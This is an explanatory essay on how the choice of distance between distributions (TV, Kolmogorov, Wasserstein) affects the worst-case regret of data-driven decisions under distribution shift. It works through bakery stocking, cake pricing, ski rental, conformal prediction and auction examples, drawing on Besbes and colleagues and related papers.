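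A loss that goes up and down many times can be safe under a small TV radius but not under a Kolmogorov radius of the same size. Suppose a bakery packs its loaves in boxes of two and wastes $1 of packaging whenever the day's total is odd. For demands between 0 and 100 loaves, this cost rises and falls 50 times, so its range is 1 and its variation is 100. Demand has always been even, with 0 and 100 loaves on 1% of days each and every even number from 2 to 98 on 2% each. Next year it is always odd, with every odd number from 1 to 99 on 2% of days each. The share of days with demand at or below any level changes by at most one percentage point, so the Kolmogorov distance is 0.01. But the average waste rises from nothing to $1 a day, which equals the variation times the distance. The TV distance between the two years is 1, so a TV radius of 0.01 would exclude this shift. It would limit the change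 in average waste to one cent a day.

If a loss only rises or only falls, its variation equals its range, so equal TV and Kolmogorov radii give the same guarantee. If it falls and then rises, as the baker's does, its variation is at most twice its range. So for most familiar losses, the choice between TV and Kolmogorov matters much less than the choice between either of them and Wasserstein.

On outcomes that span a width M, every loss satisfies

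range ≤ variation ≤ M × (Lipschitz constant).

This matches the order of the nested TV, Kolmogorov and Wasserstein balls in the last section. A larger ball includes more kinds of change, so fewer losses are safe throughout it.

Besbes and colleagues take the distance as given, as a description of the shifts a decision-maker expects, and then ask whether the loss is safe under it. They also describe an older approach, the method of probability metrics, which starts from a particular problem and constructs a distance under which small shifts have small effects. This is a sound way to find out which shifts are harmless, but it does not show that the real future will differ from the past by a small amount in that distance. That a distance makes one's loss look safe is therefore not enough reason to choose it.

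### From a fixed decision to SAA

The rules so far concern a fixed decision, whereas SAA picks its decision from the data. Let C(a, μ) be the expected cost of decision a under μ. Let â be the cheapest decision under the historical distribution ν, which SAA chooses, and let a* be the cheapest under the future distribution μ. Besbes and colleagues use a standard argument that splits the regret into three differences:

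C(â, μ) − C(a*, μ)
= [C(â, μ) − C(â, ν)]
+ [C(â, ν) − C(a*, ν)]
+ [C(a*, ν) − C(a*, μ)]

The middle difference is never positive, because no decision costs less than â under ν. The other two are each the change in one decision's cost between the two distributions. So if no decision's cost changes by more than Δ, the regret is at most 2Δ. In the bus-stop example, where â is 65 loaves and a* is 75, the three differences are 4, −4 and 4, which add up to a regret of 4.

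Combining this with the earlier rules gives

regret of SAA ≤ 2 × S × ε,

where S is the largest range, variation or Lipschitz constant, depending on the distance, that the loss has under any available decision. When S is finite, the regret shrinks at least in proportion to the radius. This is enough to make stock decisions safe under all three distances, but it gives no protection to a seller who sets prices under a Wasserstein shift.

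Researchers in statistical learning also study Δ, usually when ν is a sample from μ, to show that a model with low error on its training data will do nearly as well on new data. Here ν can be any distribution in the neighbourhood, and Δ may not approach zero even as the amount of data grows.

### From one known distribution to many unknown ones

The argument for SAA supposes that the decision-maker knows a single historical distribution exactly. Real records are finite and may mix many distributions. The reduction theorem of Besbes and colleagues, which the first section introduced, closes this gap. In its exact form, it limits the worst-case regret of a policy π, as the number of samples grows, to

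lim as η ↓ ε of sup over μ, and over ν within η of μ, of (regret of π(ν) under μ),

where π(ν) is the decision that the policy makes when it knows ν. The theorem has four conditions:

- The loss is bounded.
- The policy uses only the proportions in the record, and not its length.
- The distance is convex, which means that a mixture of distributions lies no further from μ than its components do on average.
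- As the record grows, its distance from the average of the distributions behind it tends to zero with probability 1, even if an adversary picks new distributions for every length of record.

The proof bounds the record's distance from the future distribution by its distance from the average historical distribution plus that average's distance from the future distribution. Under the fourth condition, the first distance shrinks to zero as the record grows, and convexity keeps the second at or below ε. A long record therefore lies within a radius η of the future distribution, with η only slightly above ε, and the policy treats the record exactly as it would the true historical distribution. Because the loss is bounded, rare misleading records cannot dominate the average over records.

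The Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances meet the conditions when outcomes lie in a bounded interval. The TV distance fails the fourth, since a finite record from a continuous distribution is always at a TV distance of 1 from it. Besbes and colleagues therefore use the Kolmogorov distance, since any Kolmogorov guarantee also holds for TV at the same radius. The resulting guarantee is weaker for losses that swing up and down, because it depends on the variation of the loss instead of its range. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, as for a bakery that counts whole loaves up to 100, the proportions in the record converge in TV distance, and the range rule applies directly.

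A 2012 result by Mohri and Muñoz Medina also gives the bound of twice Δ, but only for SAA and only if the set of losses is not too complex. The reduction theorem covers other policies too, which matters when SAA fails and the decision-maker needs a replacement.

With only a few samples, an adversary can gain by using several historical distributions. Besbes and colleagues prove this with a version of the ski-rental problem, in which a skier must decide how long to rent before buying. Suppose renting costs 1 a day, buying costs 21, every trip lasts 10, 11 or 32 days, and the radius allows any distribution over these lengths. After one record of 10 days and one of 32, a skier using SAA rents for ten days and then buys if the trip continues. On the two recorded trips, this would have cost 20.5 on average, compared with 21 for buying at once or never buying. If the next trip lasts 11 days, the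 skier pays 31 when renting throughout would have cost 11, so the regret is 20, which is larger than for any other pair of records.

An adversary who can use two distributions can make the first trip certain to last 10 days and the second certain to last 32, which always causes a regret of 20. With one distribution for both trips, the adversary cannot be sure of getting one trip of each length, and the highest expected regret is about 13.3. The advantage of using two distributions disappears in long records, because a thousand trips drawn from one distribution, in which 10 and 32 days are equally likely, contain about as many short trips as long ones, and SAA makes the same mistake almost every time. The theorem gives no estimate of how long a record must be before the advantage disappears.

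### Losses that almost fit

Some losses have infinite slope or variation but can be closely approximated by functions whose slope and variation are finite. To cover these losses, Besbes and colleagues define the approximation parameter λ(δ). For each decision, they approximate the loss to within δ at every outcome by a weighted sum of test functions, and find the smallest possible sum of the weights' absolute values. The largest such sum over all decisions is λ(δ). It falls as δ grows, because a rougher approximation can use smaller weights. With Müller's largest classes and δ = 0, it is at most S, the largest range, variation or Lipschitz constant.

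Between two distributions at distance ε, the average of the weighted sum changes by at most λ(δ) × ε. Replacing the loss with its approximation adds an error of at most δ under each distribution. The regret of SAA is therefore at most

2 × inf over δ ≥ 0 of { λ(δ) × ε + 2δ },

both when SAA knows the historical distribution and, if the reduction theorem applies, in the limit of long records.

Suppose the penalty for a delay of x hours is √x, and delays never exceed one hour. The slope is infinite at zero, so the slope rule gives no bound under a Wasserstein shift. But if we replace the start of the curve with a straight line of slope L and move the result up slightly, it stays within 1/(8L) of the true penalty everywhere. When delays move by ε hours on average, the expected penalty therefore changes by at most Lε + 1/(4L). For small ε, the best choice is L = 1/(2√ε), which gives a bound of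 √ε. This bound shrinks to zero as ε does, but more slowly than the bound for a straight-line penalty. With an average movement of 0.01 hours, the expected penalty can change by at most 0.1, and it changes by exactly that much if all trains used to be on time and are now 0.01 hours late.

Under the Wasserstein distance, a step loss of height 1 is different, because any function with a finite slope must miss it by at least 1/2 somewhere near the threshold. The approximation parameter is therefore infinite for every δ below 1/2, and at δ = 1/2 the formula gives only the trivial bound that the expected loss cannot change by more than 1. Under the Kolmogorov distance, borderline cases include continuous losses on a bounded interval that oscillate infinitely often and have infinite variation. Functions of finite variation can approximate these losses as closely as one likes, so the effect of a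 shift still shrinks to zero as the radius does.

Besbes and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a bounded loss has an infinite approximation parameter at δ = 0, computed with the largest class of test functions, then the ratio of the worst change in expected loss to the radius is unbounded as the radius shrinks. The change itself may still tend to zero, as the late trains show. Even a large change in expected loss need not cause any regret. Suppose the city charges the bakery $50 for crowd control on any day when demand reaches 80 loaves, however many it has baked. Every decision's cost now jumps when demand reaches 80, and the approximation parameter under the Wasserstein distance is infinite. But the charge is the same for every decision, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them, and SAA's choices and regret don't change.

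A large parameter therefore means that SAA may fail, but showing that it does fail takes a separate argument. Besbes and colleagues found that SAA did fail in the large-parameter cases they worked out, which were pricing and ski rental under Wasserstein shifts. They leave open whether a small parameter is ever necessary for SAA to do well.

### A prediction interval with a threshold

Conformal prediction adds error margins to a machine-learning model's output, and its loss has a step. Suppose a model predicts traffic speeds. The user runs it on past cases it was not trained on, records the size of each error, and finds the threshold τ that 90% of the errors do not exceed. Each new prediction then gets an interval extending τ on either side. If past and future cases come from the same distribution, about 90% of these intervals contain the true speed.

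After a shift, the share of errors at or below τ may differ. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines the coverage gap as |F(τ) − G(τ)|, where F and G are the distribution functions of the model's past and future errors. This gap is the change in the average of a step function that jumps at τ. The function's range and variation are both 1, so the gap is at most the Kolmogorov distance between the two error distributions, and at most their TV distance. The slope rule gives no bound for a step function, but if no interval of length h contains more than a share Lh of the past errors, the square-root inequality from the last section limits the gap to √(2LW).

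By the rules above, the Kolmogorov distance would be the natural choice for this loss. Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue for the Wasserstein distance over the TV distance used in earlier work, because TV does not depend on where two distributions differ. In their example, past errors are uniform between 0 and 1. One future distribution differs from the past only above 0.9, where the errors bunch together a little. In the other, extra errors near zero raise the distribution function by 0.04 over most of the range. The first shift is larger in TV distance (0.05 against 0.04), but the second is much larger in Wasserstein distance (0.0384 against 0.0025).

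The right ranking depends on what the user wants to know. In this example, the Kolmogorov distances equal the TV distances, and they rank the shifts correctly at 95% coverage, where the first causes a gap of 5 percentage points and the second a gap of 4. At 50% coverage, the first causes no gap, while the second still causes one of 4 points. Because past errors are uniform, the Wasserstein distance is exactly the average gap over all coverage levels, so it is a good guide for someone who cares about many levels. As a guarantee at a single level, √(2LW) is never tighter than the Kolmogorov distance, and here it allows gaps of about 7 points for the first shift and 28 for the second.

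Xu and colleagues also measured the average coverage gap over levels from 10% to 90%. On six datasets covering aircraft-wing noise, traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, they checked how well several distances ranked the test sets by this gap. Rank correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 for the Wasserstein distance and from 0.37 to 0.88 for TV. The Wasserstein distance did better on five datasets. TV did better on PeMSD4, a traffic dataset, with a correlation of 0.88 against 0.84 for Wasserstein. The comparison did not include the Kolmogorov distance.

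Another reason to use the Wasserstein distance is that it gives developers something to improve during training. Xu and colleagues show that a shift in the inputs can move the distribution of errors by at most the size of the shift times the Lipschitz constant of the error as a function of the input. A similar multiplier limits the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and answers. Both multipliers depend on the model. Their method reweights past cases to resemble the future inputs and trains the model with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance that remains between error distributions. The method assumes that future data are an unknown mixture of the sources in the training data.

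The method reduced coverage gaps to 3.2% across the levels tested. Its intervals were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, which widens its intervals until they reach the target coverage for every possible mixture. But unlike the worst-case method, it doesn't guarantee coverage, and its intervals are wider than those of ordinary conformal prediction because the penalty makes the model's predictions less accurate.

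## How much does the choice of distance change a decision?

Besbes and colleagues studied three decisions: how much to stock, what price to charge, and when to stop renting something and buy it. For each, they compared the worst-case regret of SAA with the lowest that any policy can achieve, given a long record and knowledge of the distance and the radius. The table shows how these regrets grow with the radius ε and M, the largest possible demand, value or trip length. It leaves out constant factors such as the cost of a missed sale or the price of skis.

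| Decision | Policy | Kolmogorov or TV | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | SAA | Mε | ε |
| Stock | Best possible | Mε | ε |
| Price | SAA | Mε | M |
| Price | Best possible | Mε | √(Mε) |
| Rent or buy | SAA | Mε | does not shrink with ε |
| Rent or buy | Best possible | ε, up to a logarithmic factor | √ε |

The radii in the two columns are not directly comparable, because only a Wasserstein radius has the units of the outcome, such as loaves, dollars or days. The Kolmogorov entries also hold for TV. Every TV ball lies inside the Kolmogorov ball of the same radius, so any guarantee for the Kolmogorov ball also holds for the TV ball. The worst cases are the same too, because they only move a share ε of the mass from one outcome to another, which makes the two distances equal.

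### Choosing stock

Suppose a large bakery faces a demand of up to 1,000 loaves a day and, as before, each missed sale costs 3 and each unsold loaf costs 1. For any order size, the variation of the cost is at most 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 and its slope is at most 3. The variation rule therefore limits SAA's worst-case regret to 2 × 3,000 × 0.01 = 60 a day under a Kolmogorov radius of 0.01. Under a Wasserstein radius of ε loaves, the slope rule limits it to 2 × 3 × ε = 6ε a day.

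To find out how much of this regret is unavoidable, Besbes and colleagues use an argument with two futures and one history. They choose two future distributions and a historical distribution that lies within the radius of both. Whichever future is coming, the records come from the same historical distribution, so a policy makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Its worst-case regret is at least its average regret over the two futures, whatever weights we give them, and no policy can have a lower average than the best single decision:

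worst-case regret of any policy ≥ min over a of [ w × (regret of a in future 1) + (1 − w) × (regret of a in future 2) ].

This holds for records of any length and for policies that choose at random. The empty and busy futures in the first section were an extreme case because the shift had no limit. Here the radius keeps the two futures close together, so the unavoidable regret is smaller.

For the large bakery, let demand be 1,000 loaves on busy days and 0 on all others. In the historical distribution, 25% of days are busy, so every order from 0 to 1,000 has the same average cost, because the critical fractile is 0.75 and exactly 75% of days have no demand. Consider two possible futures, one with 26% busy days and one with 24%, each at a Kolmogorov distance of 0.01 from the history. An order of a loaves has an average cost of 780 − 0.04a in the busier future, where the best order is 1,000,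 and 720 + 0.04a in the quieter one, where the best order is 0. Its regret is therefore 0.04 × (1,000 − a) in the busier future and 0.04 × a in the quieter one. These two regrets average 20 for every a, so at least one of them is 20 or more, and no policy can guarantee a regret below 20 a day.

Besbes and colleagues thus put the regret at no less than 20 for any policy and no more than 60 for SAA. We can narrow this range by bounding the change in the cost difference between two orders, rather than the change in each order's cost separately. An order of 1,000 loaves costs 1,000 more than an order of 0 if nobody comes and 3,000 less if demand is 1,000. The difference falls steadily by 4,000 between these two cases, so a Kolmogorov shift of 0.01 can change its average by at most 40, and the change is smaller for any other pair of orders. SAA's order had the lowest average cost under the historical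 distribution, so its regret is at most 40.

SAA's regret can get arbitrarily close to 40, so its worst case is exactly twice the lower bound of 20. If slightly more than 25% of past days were busy, SAA orders 1,000 loaves, and if the share of busy days then falls by one percentage point, the regret is just under 40. When almost exactly a quarter of past days were busy, a baker who wanted a worst-case regret of 20 would order about 500 loaves, even though demand was never close to 500 on any past day.

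In the same example, moving 1% of days between 0 and 1,000 loaves shifts demand by 10 loaves on average, so at a Wasserstein radius of 10 loaves the two figures are again 20 and 40. At a radius of one loaf they are 2 and 4, even if the largest possible demand is a million loaves. A Kolmogorov guarantee, however, weakens as the largest possible demand grows, because demand on the few unreliable days can then be more extreme. With either distance, SAA places the same order, and its worst-case regret is at most twice the lowest possible. The choice of distance therefore matters little to a baker, except for working out how large the regret might be.

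### Setting a price

A cake seller who charges x earns x from each customer whose limit (the most they would pay) is at least x, and nothing from the rest. Revenue as a function of the customer's limit is therefore a single step of height x. If no customer's limit exceeds M, the function's range and variation are at most M, so SAA's worst-case regret is at most 2Mε under a Kolmogorov or TV radius of ε. With M = $100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is $2 per customer. At any given price, the share of customers who buy can change by at most one percentage point, so revenue can change by at most $1 per customer.

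Besbes and colleagues show that no policy can guarantee regret below Mε/2, or 50 cents here. Two possible futures give the same figure. Suppose half of past customers would have paid up to $50 and the other half up to $100. In one future, 51% would pay $100, and in the other, 49% would. A price of $50 always earns $50 per customer, while a price of $100 earns $51 or $49. Each price therefore has a regret of $1 in one future and none in the other. Any other price earns less in both futures than one of these two, so the regret of any policy averages at least 50 cents across the two futures.

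With the Wasserstein distance, by contrast, Besbes and colleagues conclude that SAA's worst-case regret is M at any positive radius, even with an infinitely long record. No policy could do worse, because revenue always lies between 0 and M. Suppose every past customer would have paid up to $100 and every future customer will pay up to $99.90. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups is 10 cents. SAA charges $100 and sells nothing, while a seller who charged $99.90 would sell to everyone, so SAA's regret is $99.90 per customer. If customers' limits fall by only a hundredth of a cent, SAA still sells nothing, and its regret is even closer to $100. The Kolmogorov distance between the two groups is 1, so a Kolmogorov neighbourhood of any radius below 1 excludes this example.

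SAA is vulnerable in this way because it always charges the limit of some recorded customer. Any price between two recorded limits can be raised to the higher one without losing a recorded customer. This is dangerous only if many customers have the same or nearly the same limit. If the density of future customers' limits is at most B, then by the square-root inequality from the second section, a Wasserstein radius of ε implies a Kolmogorov distance of at most √(2Bε), and SAA's regret is at most 2M√(2Bε). For limits spread evenly between $0 and $100 and a radius of 10 cents, this is about $9. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero with the radius. There is no such guarantee when most customers' limits are concentrated at $20 and $100.

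### A discount that makes pricing safe

Charging slightly less than SAA recommends protects the seller. The last section's bound of twice Δ can't show this, because Δ compares revenue at the same price before and after the shift, and that revenue can collapse. Besbes and colleagues instead compare past revenue at one price with future revenue at a slightly lower price.

Let S_ν(x) and S_μ(x) be the shares of past and future customers who would pay at least x, and take two prices x₁ < x₂.

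1. Fewer customers buy at higher prices. So at every price x between x₁ and x₂, S_ν(x) is at least S_ν(x₂) and S_μ(x) is at most S_μ(x₁).
2. Over this whole stretch, the gap between the two curves is therefore at least S_ν(x₂) − S_μ(x₁), and the area between them is at least (x₂ − x₁) times that amount.
3. The total area between the curves is the Wasserstein distance W, so S_ν(x₂) − S_μ(x₁) ≤ W / (x₂ − x₁).

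In words, if a seller lowers the price by δ, the share of customers who buy can't fall short of its old level by more than W/δ, because the missing customers must have moved by at least δ. The seller gives up at most δ on each sale and loses at most M on each missing customer, so

(past revenue at x₂) − (future revenue at x₁) ≤ (x₂ − x₁) + M × W / (x₂ − x₁).

A small discount leaves many customers able to slip below the price, and a large one wastes revenue. With W = ε, the right-hand side is smallest when the discount is √(Mε), where both terms equal √(Mε) and the total is 2√(Mε). The regret of the discounted price then splits into two parts:

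regret = [best future revenue − best past revenue] + [best past revenue − future revenue at the discounted price].

The second part is at most 2√(Mε), by the inequality with x₂ as SAA's price. So is the first. To see this, exchange the roles of past and future. A seller who had charged √(Mε) less than the best future price would have earned, from past customers, at least the best future revenue minus 2√(Mε), and the best past revenue can't be lower than that. The total regret is therefore at most 4√(Mε). (If the discount would make the price negative, the seller charges nothing and loses even less.)

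With M = $100 and a radius of 10 cents, the discount is √10, or about $3.16, so a seller whose past customers would all have paid $100 now charges $96.84. If the most customers will pay drops to $99.90, the seller's regret is $3.06, compared with $99.90 without the discount. For any record of past customers, the regret is guaranteed to be at most about $12.65.

The $3.16 discount is much larger than the 10-cent Wasserstein radius because the radius limits only the average movement, so a few customers can move much further than 10 cents. Suppose the seller takes only 20 cents off and charges $99.80. If half of all customers lower their limits to just below $99.80, the average movement is about 10 cents. The seller then earns $49.90 per customer, when a slightly lower price would have earned almost $99.80. At $96.84, only about 3% of customers can lower their limits below the price within the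 same radius.

No policy can improve on this square-root rate, because Besbes and colleagues prove that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least √(Mε)/4, which is 79 cents here. For these numbers, we can find a stronger limit by comparing two futures. In the first, every customer would pay $100. In the second, 10% would pay only $98 and the rest would pay $100. The historical distribution lies halfway between them, with 5% at $98, so it is 10 cents from each. A price of $100 earns $100 in the first future and $90 in the second, while a price of $98 earns $98 in both. The regrets are therefore $0 and $8 for the higher price, and $2 and $0 for the lower one. If the first future has a weight of four fifths, both prices have an average regret of $1.60, and every other price does worse. No amount of historical data can therefore bring the worst-case regret below $1.60.

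A seller could also get this discount from DRO, which picks the price with the highest worst-case revenue over the ball. When all past customers would have paid $100, a price of 100 − δ loses at most a fraction 0.1/δ of them, so its worst-case revenue is (100 − δ) × (1 − 0.1/δ). This is highest at δ = √10, the same $3.16 discount, which guarantees revenue of about $93.78. More generally, Besbes and colleagues prove that a version of DRO that can randomise its price also achieves the square-root rate for pricing under a Wasserstein shift. Their proof works whenever the best achievable result changes little between nearby distributions, even if the best decision changes a lot. They also show that a version that minimises worst-case regret is essentially optimal for long records. They leave open how to compute either version efficiently, while the discount is easy to apply for anyone who can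 compute SAA's price, because it only requires subtracting √(Mε).

### Renting or buying skis

In the ski-rental problem, renting costs 1 a day and buying costs b. A decision x means renting for x days and buying if the trip continues. A trip of ξ days costs ξ if it ends by day x, and x + b otherwise. Computer scientists use the problem to model many choices between a running cost and a one-off payment. Besbes and colleagues treat it in an appendix to their June 2024 preprint, and name only stock and pricing as examples in the abstract of the journal version.

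Suppose skis cost 10 to buy, no trip lasts longer than 365 days and the Kolmogorov radius is 0.01. If the skier plans to buy on day x, the total cost rises by 1 for each day the trip lasts up to day x, then jumps by 10. Its variation is therefore at most 365 + 10 = 375, and SAA's regret is at most 2 × 375 × 0.01 = 7.5 per trip. This is a weak guarantee, because buying at the start never costs more than 10.

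SAA can lose several days' rent per trip. If a tenth of the remaining trips in the record end each day, skiers still on the slopes can expect about ten more days, however long they have already skied, so continuing to rent costs the same as buying. If trips in the record are very slightly shorter than this, SAA's policy is never to buy. If 1% of all trips then last the whole year instead of one day, the average cost of renting throughout rises by 364 × 0.01 = 3.64 days' rent, while a skier who buys at the start still pays 10. The regret is about 3.6 days' rent per trip, and it would grow in proportion to the length of the season.

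A limit on the rental time removes most of this risk. In *Learning Online Algorithms with Distributional Advice*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2021) proposed following SAA but buying after C days at the latest. Besbes and colleagues analyse this policy with C = b × ln(1/ε), which is about 46 days in the example. The limit reduces the variation of the cost from 375 to about 56, so a Kolmogorov shift of 0.01 can change the average cost by at most about 0.56.

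The cap can also add to costs, because renting for longer than 46 days may be cheaper on the past data. But SAA chooses to rent that long only if enough trips end along the way to justify the rent. Between any day x and the cap, the average rent per trip must be no more than b times the share of trips that end in that period. The share of trips still going must therefore fall at least exponentially, so at most e^(−C/b) of all trips can outlast the cap, which is 1% when C is 46 days and b is 10. Buying skis on those trips costs at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, averaged over all trips.

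The two amounts add up to 0.66. The proof needs this allowance twice, once for the move from the historical to the future distribution and once for the difference between the best costs under the two. The guaranteed regret is therefore

2 × b × [ln(1/ε) + 2] × ε,

or about 1.32 per trip. (The preprint states half of this, but its proof supports only the doubled figure.) The length of the season no longer appears in the formula. In the example where 1% of all trips came to last the whole year instead of one day, the capped policy has a regret of only about 0.55, because it spends 56 on each of those trips instead of 365.

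Two possible futures again give a lower bound on regret. Trips last either 7.5 or 12.5 days, and 50.5% are short in the first future and 49.5% in the second. Renting throughout costs 9.975 on average in the first future and 10.025 in the second, while buying at the start costs 10 in both. If the futures are weighted equally, both decisions have an average regret of 0.0125, which is bε/8, and buying after 7.5 days does much worse. The lower bound and the capped policy's guarantee both shrink roughly in proportion to the radius. They differ by a logarithmic factor and a large constant, so at a radius of 0.01 the guarantee is about 100 times the lower bound.

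Under a Wasserstein shift, the danger is that trips end just after the skier buys. Suppose three quarters of past trips lasted 5 days and the rest lasted 365. SAA rents for 5 days and then buys, at an average cost of 7.5. If the short trips now last 5.01 days, about a quarter of an hour longer, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.0075 days, but every skier buys on day 5 and every trip costs 15. Renting for 5.01 days before buying would have cost 7.51 on average, so the regret is 7.49. Besbes and colleagues prove that SAA's worst-case regret is at least b/2 at any small positive radius, and that it is at most 2(b + ε) however long the season. Small changes in trip length can make the skier buy needlessly or at the wrong time, but each mistake costs about the price of the skis, whereas a cake seller can lose the whole value of every sale.

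The remedy is similar to the one for pricing, where a slightly lower price can't lose much revenue but a slightly higher one can lose every customer. Renting slightly longer costs the skier at most the extra rent, while buying slightly sooner can cost the full price of the skis, so the safe change is to wait longer. If the skier waits an extra δ days, a trip that used to end before the original buying time leads to a purchase only if it has grown by at least δ. At most a share ε/δ of trips can grow that much, and each costs an extra b. Balancing the extra rent against the cost of these purchases gives a delay of √(bε).

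With b = 10 and a radius of ε = 0.01 days, the delay is about 0.32 days, or seven and a half hours. This delay reduces the regret in the example from 7.49 to about 0.08. The delayed policy's worst-case regret is at most 4√(bε) + 2ε, or about 1.28 here, and no policy can have a worst-case regret below √(bε)/4, or about 0.08.

Kolmogorov and TV distances shift the skier's decision in the opposite direction from Wasserstein distance. A Kolmogorov or TV radius allows a few trips to become extremely long, so the skier should set a latest buying date. A Wasserstein radius allows many trips to become slightly longer, so the skier should buy a little later than SAA recommends. If the records favour renting all year, the skier buys after 46 days under Kolmogorov or TV and never buys under Wasserstein. If the records favour buying after 5 days, the skier still does so under Kolmogorov but waits until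 day 5.32 under Wasserstein.

### Auctions with unreliable records

An auction uses bids to determine who wins and what they pay. A seller who knows how bidders' values are distributed can design the auction to maximize expected revenue, for instance by setting a reserve price below which the item stays unsold. Like the cake seller, an auctioneer who relies on past bids must consider how future values will differ.

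Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis (2020) studied this problem under several distances in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence*. Their most general result covers sales of several items whose values may be related, such as a camera and its lens, and uses the Prokhorov distance, which lets every value move slightly and a few values move anywhere. They construct an auction from an approximate distribution of values, and its revenue is nearly optimal for every true distribution close to that approximation. For a single item, they extend this to the Lévy distance, which compares two cumulative curves but allows small errors in both value and probability. Both neighbourhoods contain the fall from $100 to $99.90, so an auction with such a guarantee must leave some room below the recorded values, as the discounted price does. Besbes and colleagues showed that their own approximation parameter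 also yields the earlier paper's result for SAA under the Kolmogorov distance.

All these results for pricing under a Kolmogorov shift depend on a largest possible value M. Without this cap, the possible regret is unlimited. If one bidder in 200 would pay a million dollars, for example, a Kolmogorov radius of 0.01 allows all such bidders to disappear. Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, removed the cap by measuring the share of the best possible revenue that the auction earns, instead of regret, and by restricting the shape of the true distribution.

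Their weaker condition, regularity, requires revenue to be a concave function of the share of bidders who would buy. Their stronger condition, a monotone hazard rate, requires that the rate at which the remaining buyers drop out never falls as the price rises, which excludes distributions with many extremely high values. When the recorded distribution is within a Kolmogorov distance of α of the true one, their auctions lose a share of revenue proportional to α under the stronger condition and to √α under the weaker one. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates.

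With a single bidder, we can derive the square root directly. Suppose α is 0.01 and the best price sells to fewer than 10% of bidders. The seller could lower the price until 10% would buy and still earn at least 90% of the maximum, because the revenue curve is concave and never negative. The seller doesn't know the true curve, but can subtract one percentage point from the recorded share of buyers at every price and choose the price with the highest revenue on this cautious estimate.

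At the price where 10% truly buy, at least 9% buy in the record, so the cautious estimate is at least 8%, or four fifths of the true share. The chosen price has an estimated revenue at least as high as this price does, and its true revenue can't be lower than its estimate. The seller therefore earns at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the maximum revenue, or at least 80% if the best price already sells to 10% or more. For a general α, the same argument shows that the seller earns at least (1 − √α)(1 − 2√α) of the maximum, so the loss is at most about 3√α.

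## What does it cost to guard against the wrong kind of shift?

Each remedy in the last section suits one distance and can lose money under another. A cake seller who expects a Kolmogorov shift and follows SAA can lose almost all revenue if every customer's limit falls slightly. A seller who expects a Wasserstein shift and takes $3.16 off a $100 cake gives up that amount on every sale if customers don't change. Besbes and colleagues left open whether one policy could do well when the distance, the radius or both are unknown.

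Feng studied a seller who knows the radius but must use a single pricing policy, whichever distance applies. Feng limits the policy's worst-case regret under Kolmogorov shifts to b and asks how low its worst-case regret under Wasserstein shifts can then be. Prices are scaled so that no customer would pay more than 1, and both neighbourhoods have radius ε. On this scale, the Wasserstein neighbourhood contains the Kolmogorov neighbourhood, and SAA meets the limit whenever b is at least 2ε.

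### One history with two best prices

Suppose ε is 0.01, and a long record shows that 40% of past customers would have paid up to 0.5 and the other 60% up to 1. The future might match the past, or a third of the higher-paying customers (20% of all customers) might lower their limits from 1 to 0.95. The average movement in the second case is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so that future is within the Wasserstein radius. Its Kolmogorov distance from the past is 0.2, far outside the Kolmogorov radius.

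| Price | Revenue if nothing changes | Regret | Revenue in the shifted future | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

A strict Kolmogorov allowance of 0.02 rules out always charging 0.95, because that loses 0.03 if nothing changes. The seller can still randomize, charging 0.95 two thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. The average regret is then 0.02 if nothing changes and about 0.057 in the shifted future. Without the allowance, the seller would charge 0.95 85% of the time, and the average regret would be about 0.026 in either future. The allowance more than doubles the worst-case regret, however long the record is.

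Comparing only two futures can understate the cost. In another of Feng's examples with ε = 0.01, a quarter of past customers would have paid up to 0.5 and the rest up to about 0.647. The seller fears that the lower limit will fall to 0.46 or that the higher one will fall to about 0.633. SAA charges 0.5, which loses 0.11 if the lower limit falls, because a quarter of customers stop buying. The best protection against Wasserstein shifts is to charge 0.633 for 88% of the time and 0.5 otherwise, so the seller usually charges more than SAA would. This policy has a worst-case regret of 0.022 under both distances. Lowering the Kolmogorov allowance to 0.02 raises the Wasserstein regret to about 0.029. Considering the feared futures one at a time would show only that the regret must be at least 0.012.

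### The trade-off between the two guarantees

These examples use a few hand-picked distributions. To show that the conflict is more general, Feng considers all future distributions in which an interval of length u contains at most a share 5u^α of customers, for a fixed α between 0 and 1. A smaller α allows customers to cluster more tightly. With α = 1/2, for example, up to 5% of customers can have limits within an interval of length 0.0001. For small radii and long records, the lowest possible Wasserstein regret is, up to constant factors,

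max { √ε, min { ε^(α/(1+α)), ε/b } }.

| Kolmogorov allowance b | Lowest Wasserstein regret | Effect of a larger allowance |
|---|---|---|
| From 2ε to about ε^(1/(1+α)) | ε^(α/(1+α)) | None on the rate, and SAA is already good enough |
| From about ε^(1/(1+α)) to about √ε | ε/b | Doubling the allowance roughly halves the regret |
| Above about √ε | √ε | None on the rate |

With α = 1/2 and a radius of one millionth, the regret, ignoring constants, is about 0.01 for any allowance up to 0.0001. It falls to 0.002 at an allowance of 0.0005 and to 0.001 at an allowance of 0.001, and larger allowances don't reduce it further.

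The middle row depends on how the seller's discount compares with the distance customers move. Suppose everyone buys at the best historical price, so that a discount of b costs exactly b if nothing changes. With an allowance of b, the seller can then discount by at most about b. An adversary can lower the most that some customers will pay by slightly more than the discount, and an average movement of ε is enough to do this to a share ε/b of customers.

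If the allowance is very small, ε/b is large, but that large a share of customers can't drop below the price because too few have limits close to it. At most a share of about h^α have limits within h of the price. Moving them all by h uses up the radius when h × h^α = ε, which makes their share ε^(α/(1+α)). Gaunt and Li found the same exponent when they converted Wasserstein into Kolmogorov distances for densities with infinite peaks. At the other end of the table, a discount larger than about √ε costs more than the customers it protects are worth.

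Regret that shrinks at the right rate may still be several times the minimum. Feng proves that a policy needs a Kolmogorov allowance of at least about 0.037√ε to achieve exactly the lowest possible Wasserstein regret, and that 1.41√ε is enough. An allowance proportional to ε is therefore too small when the radius is small.

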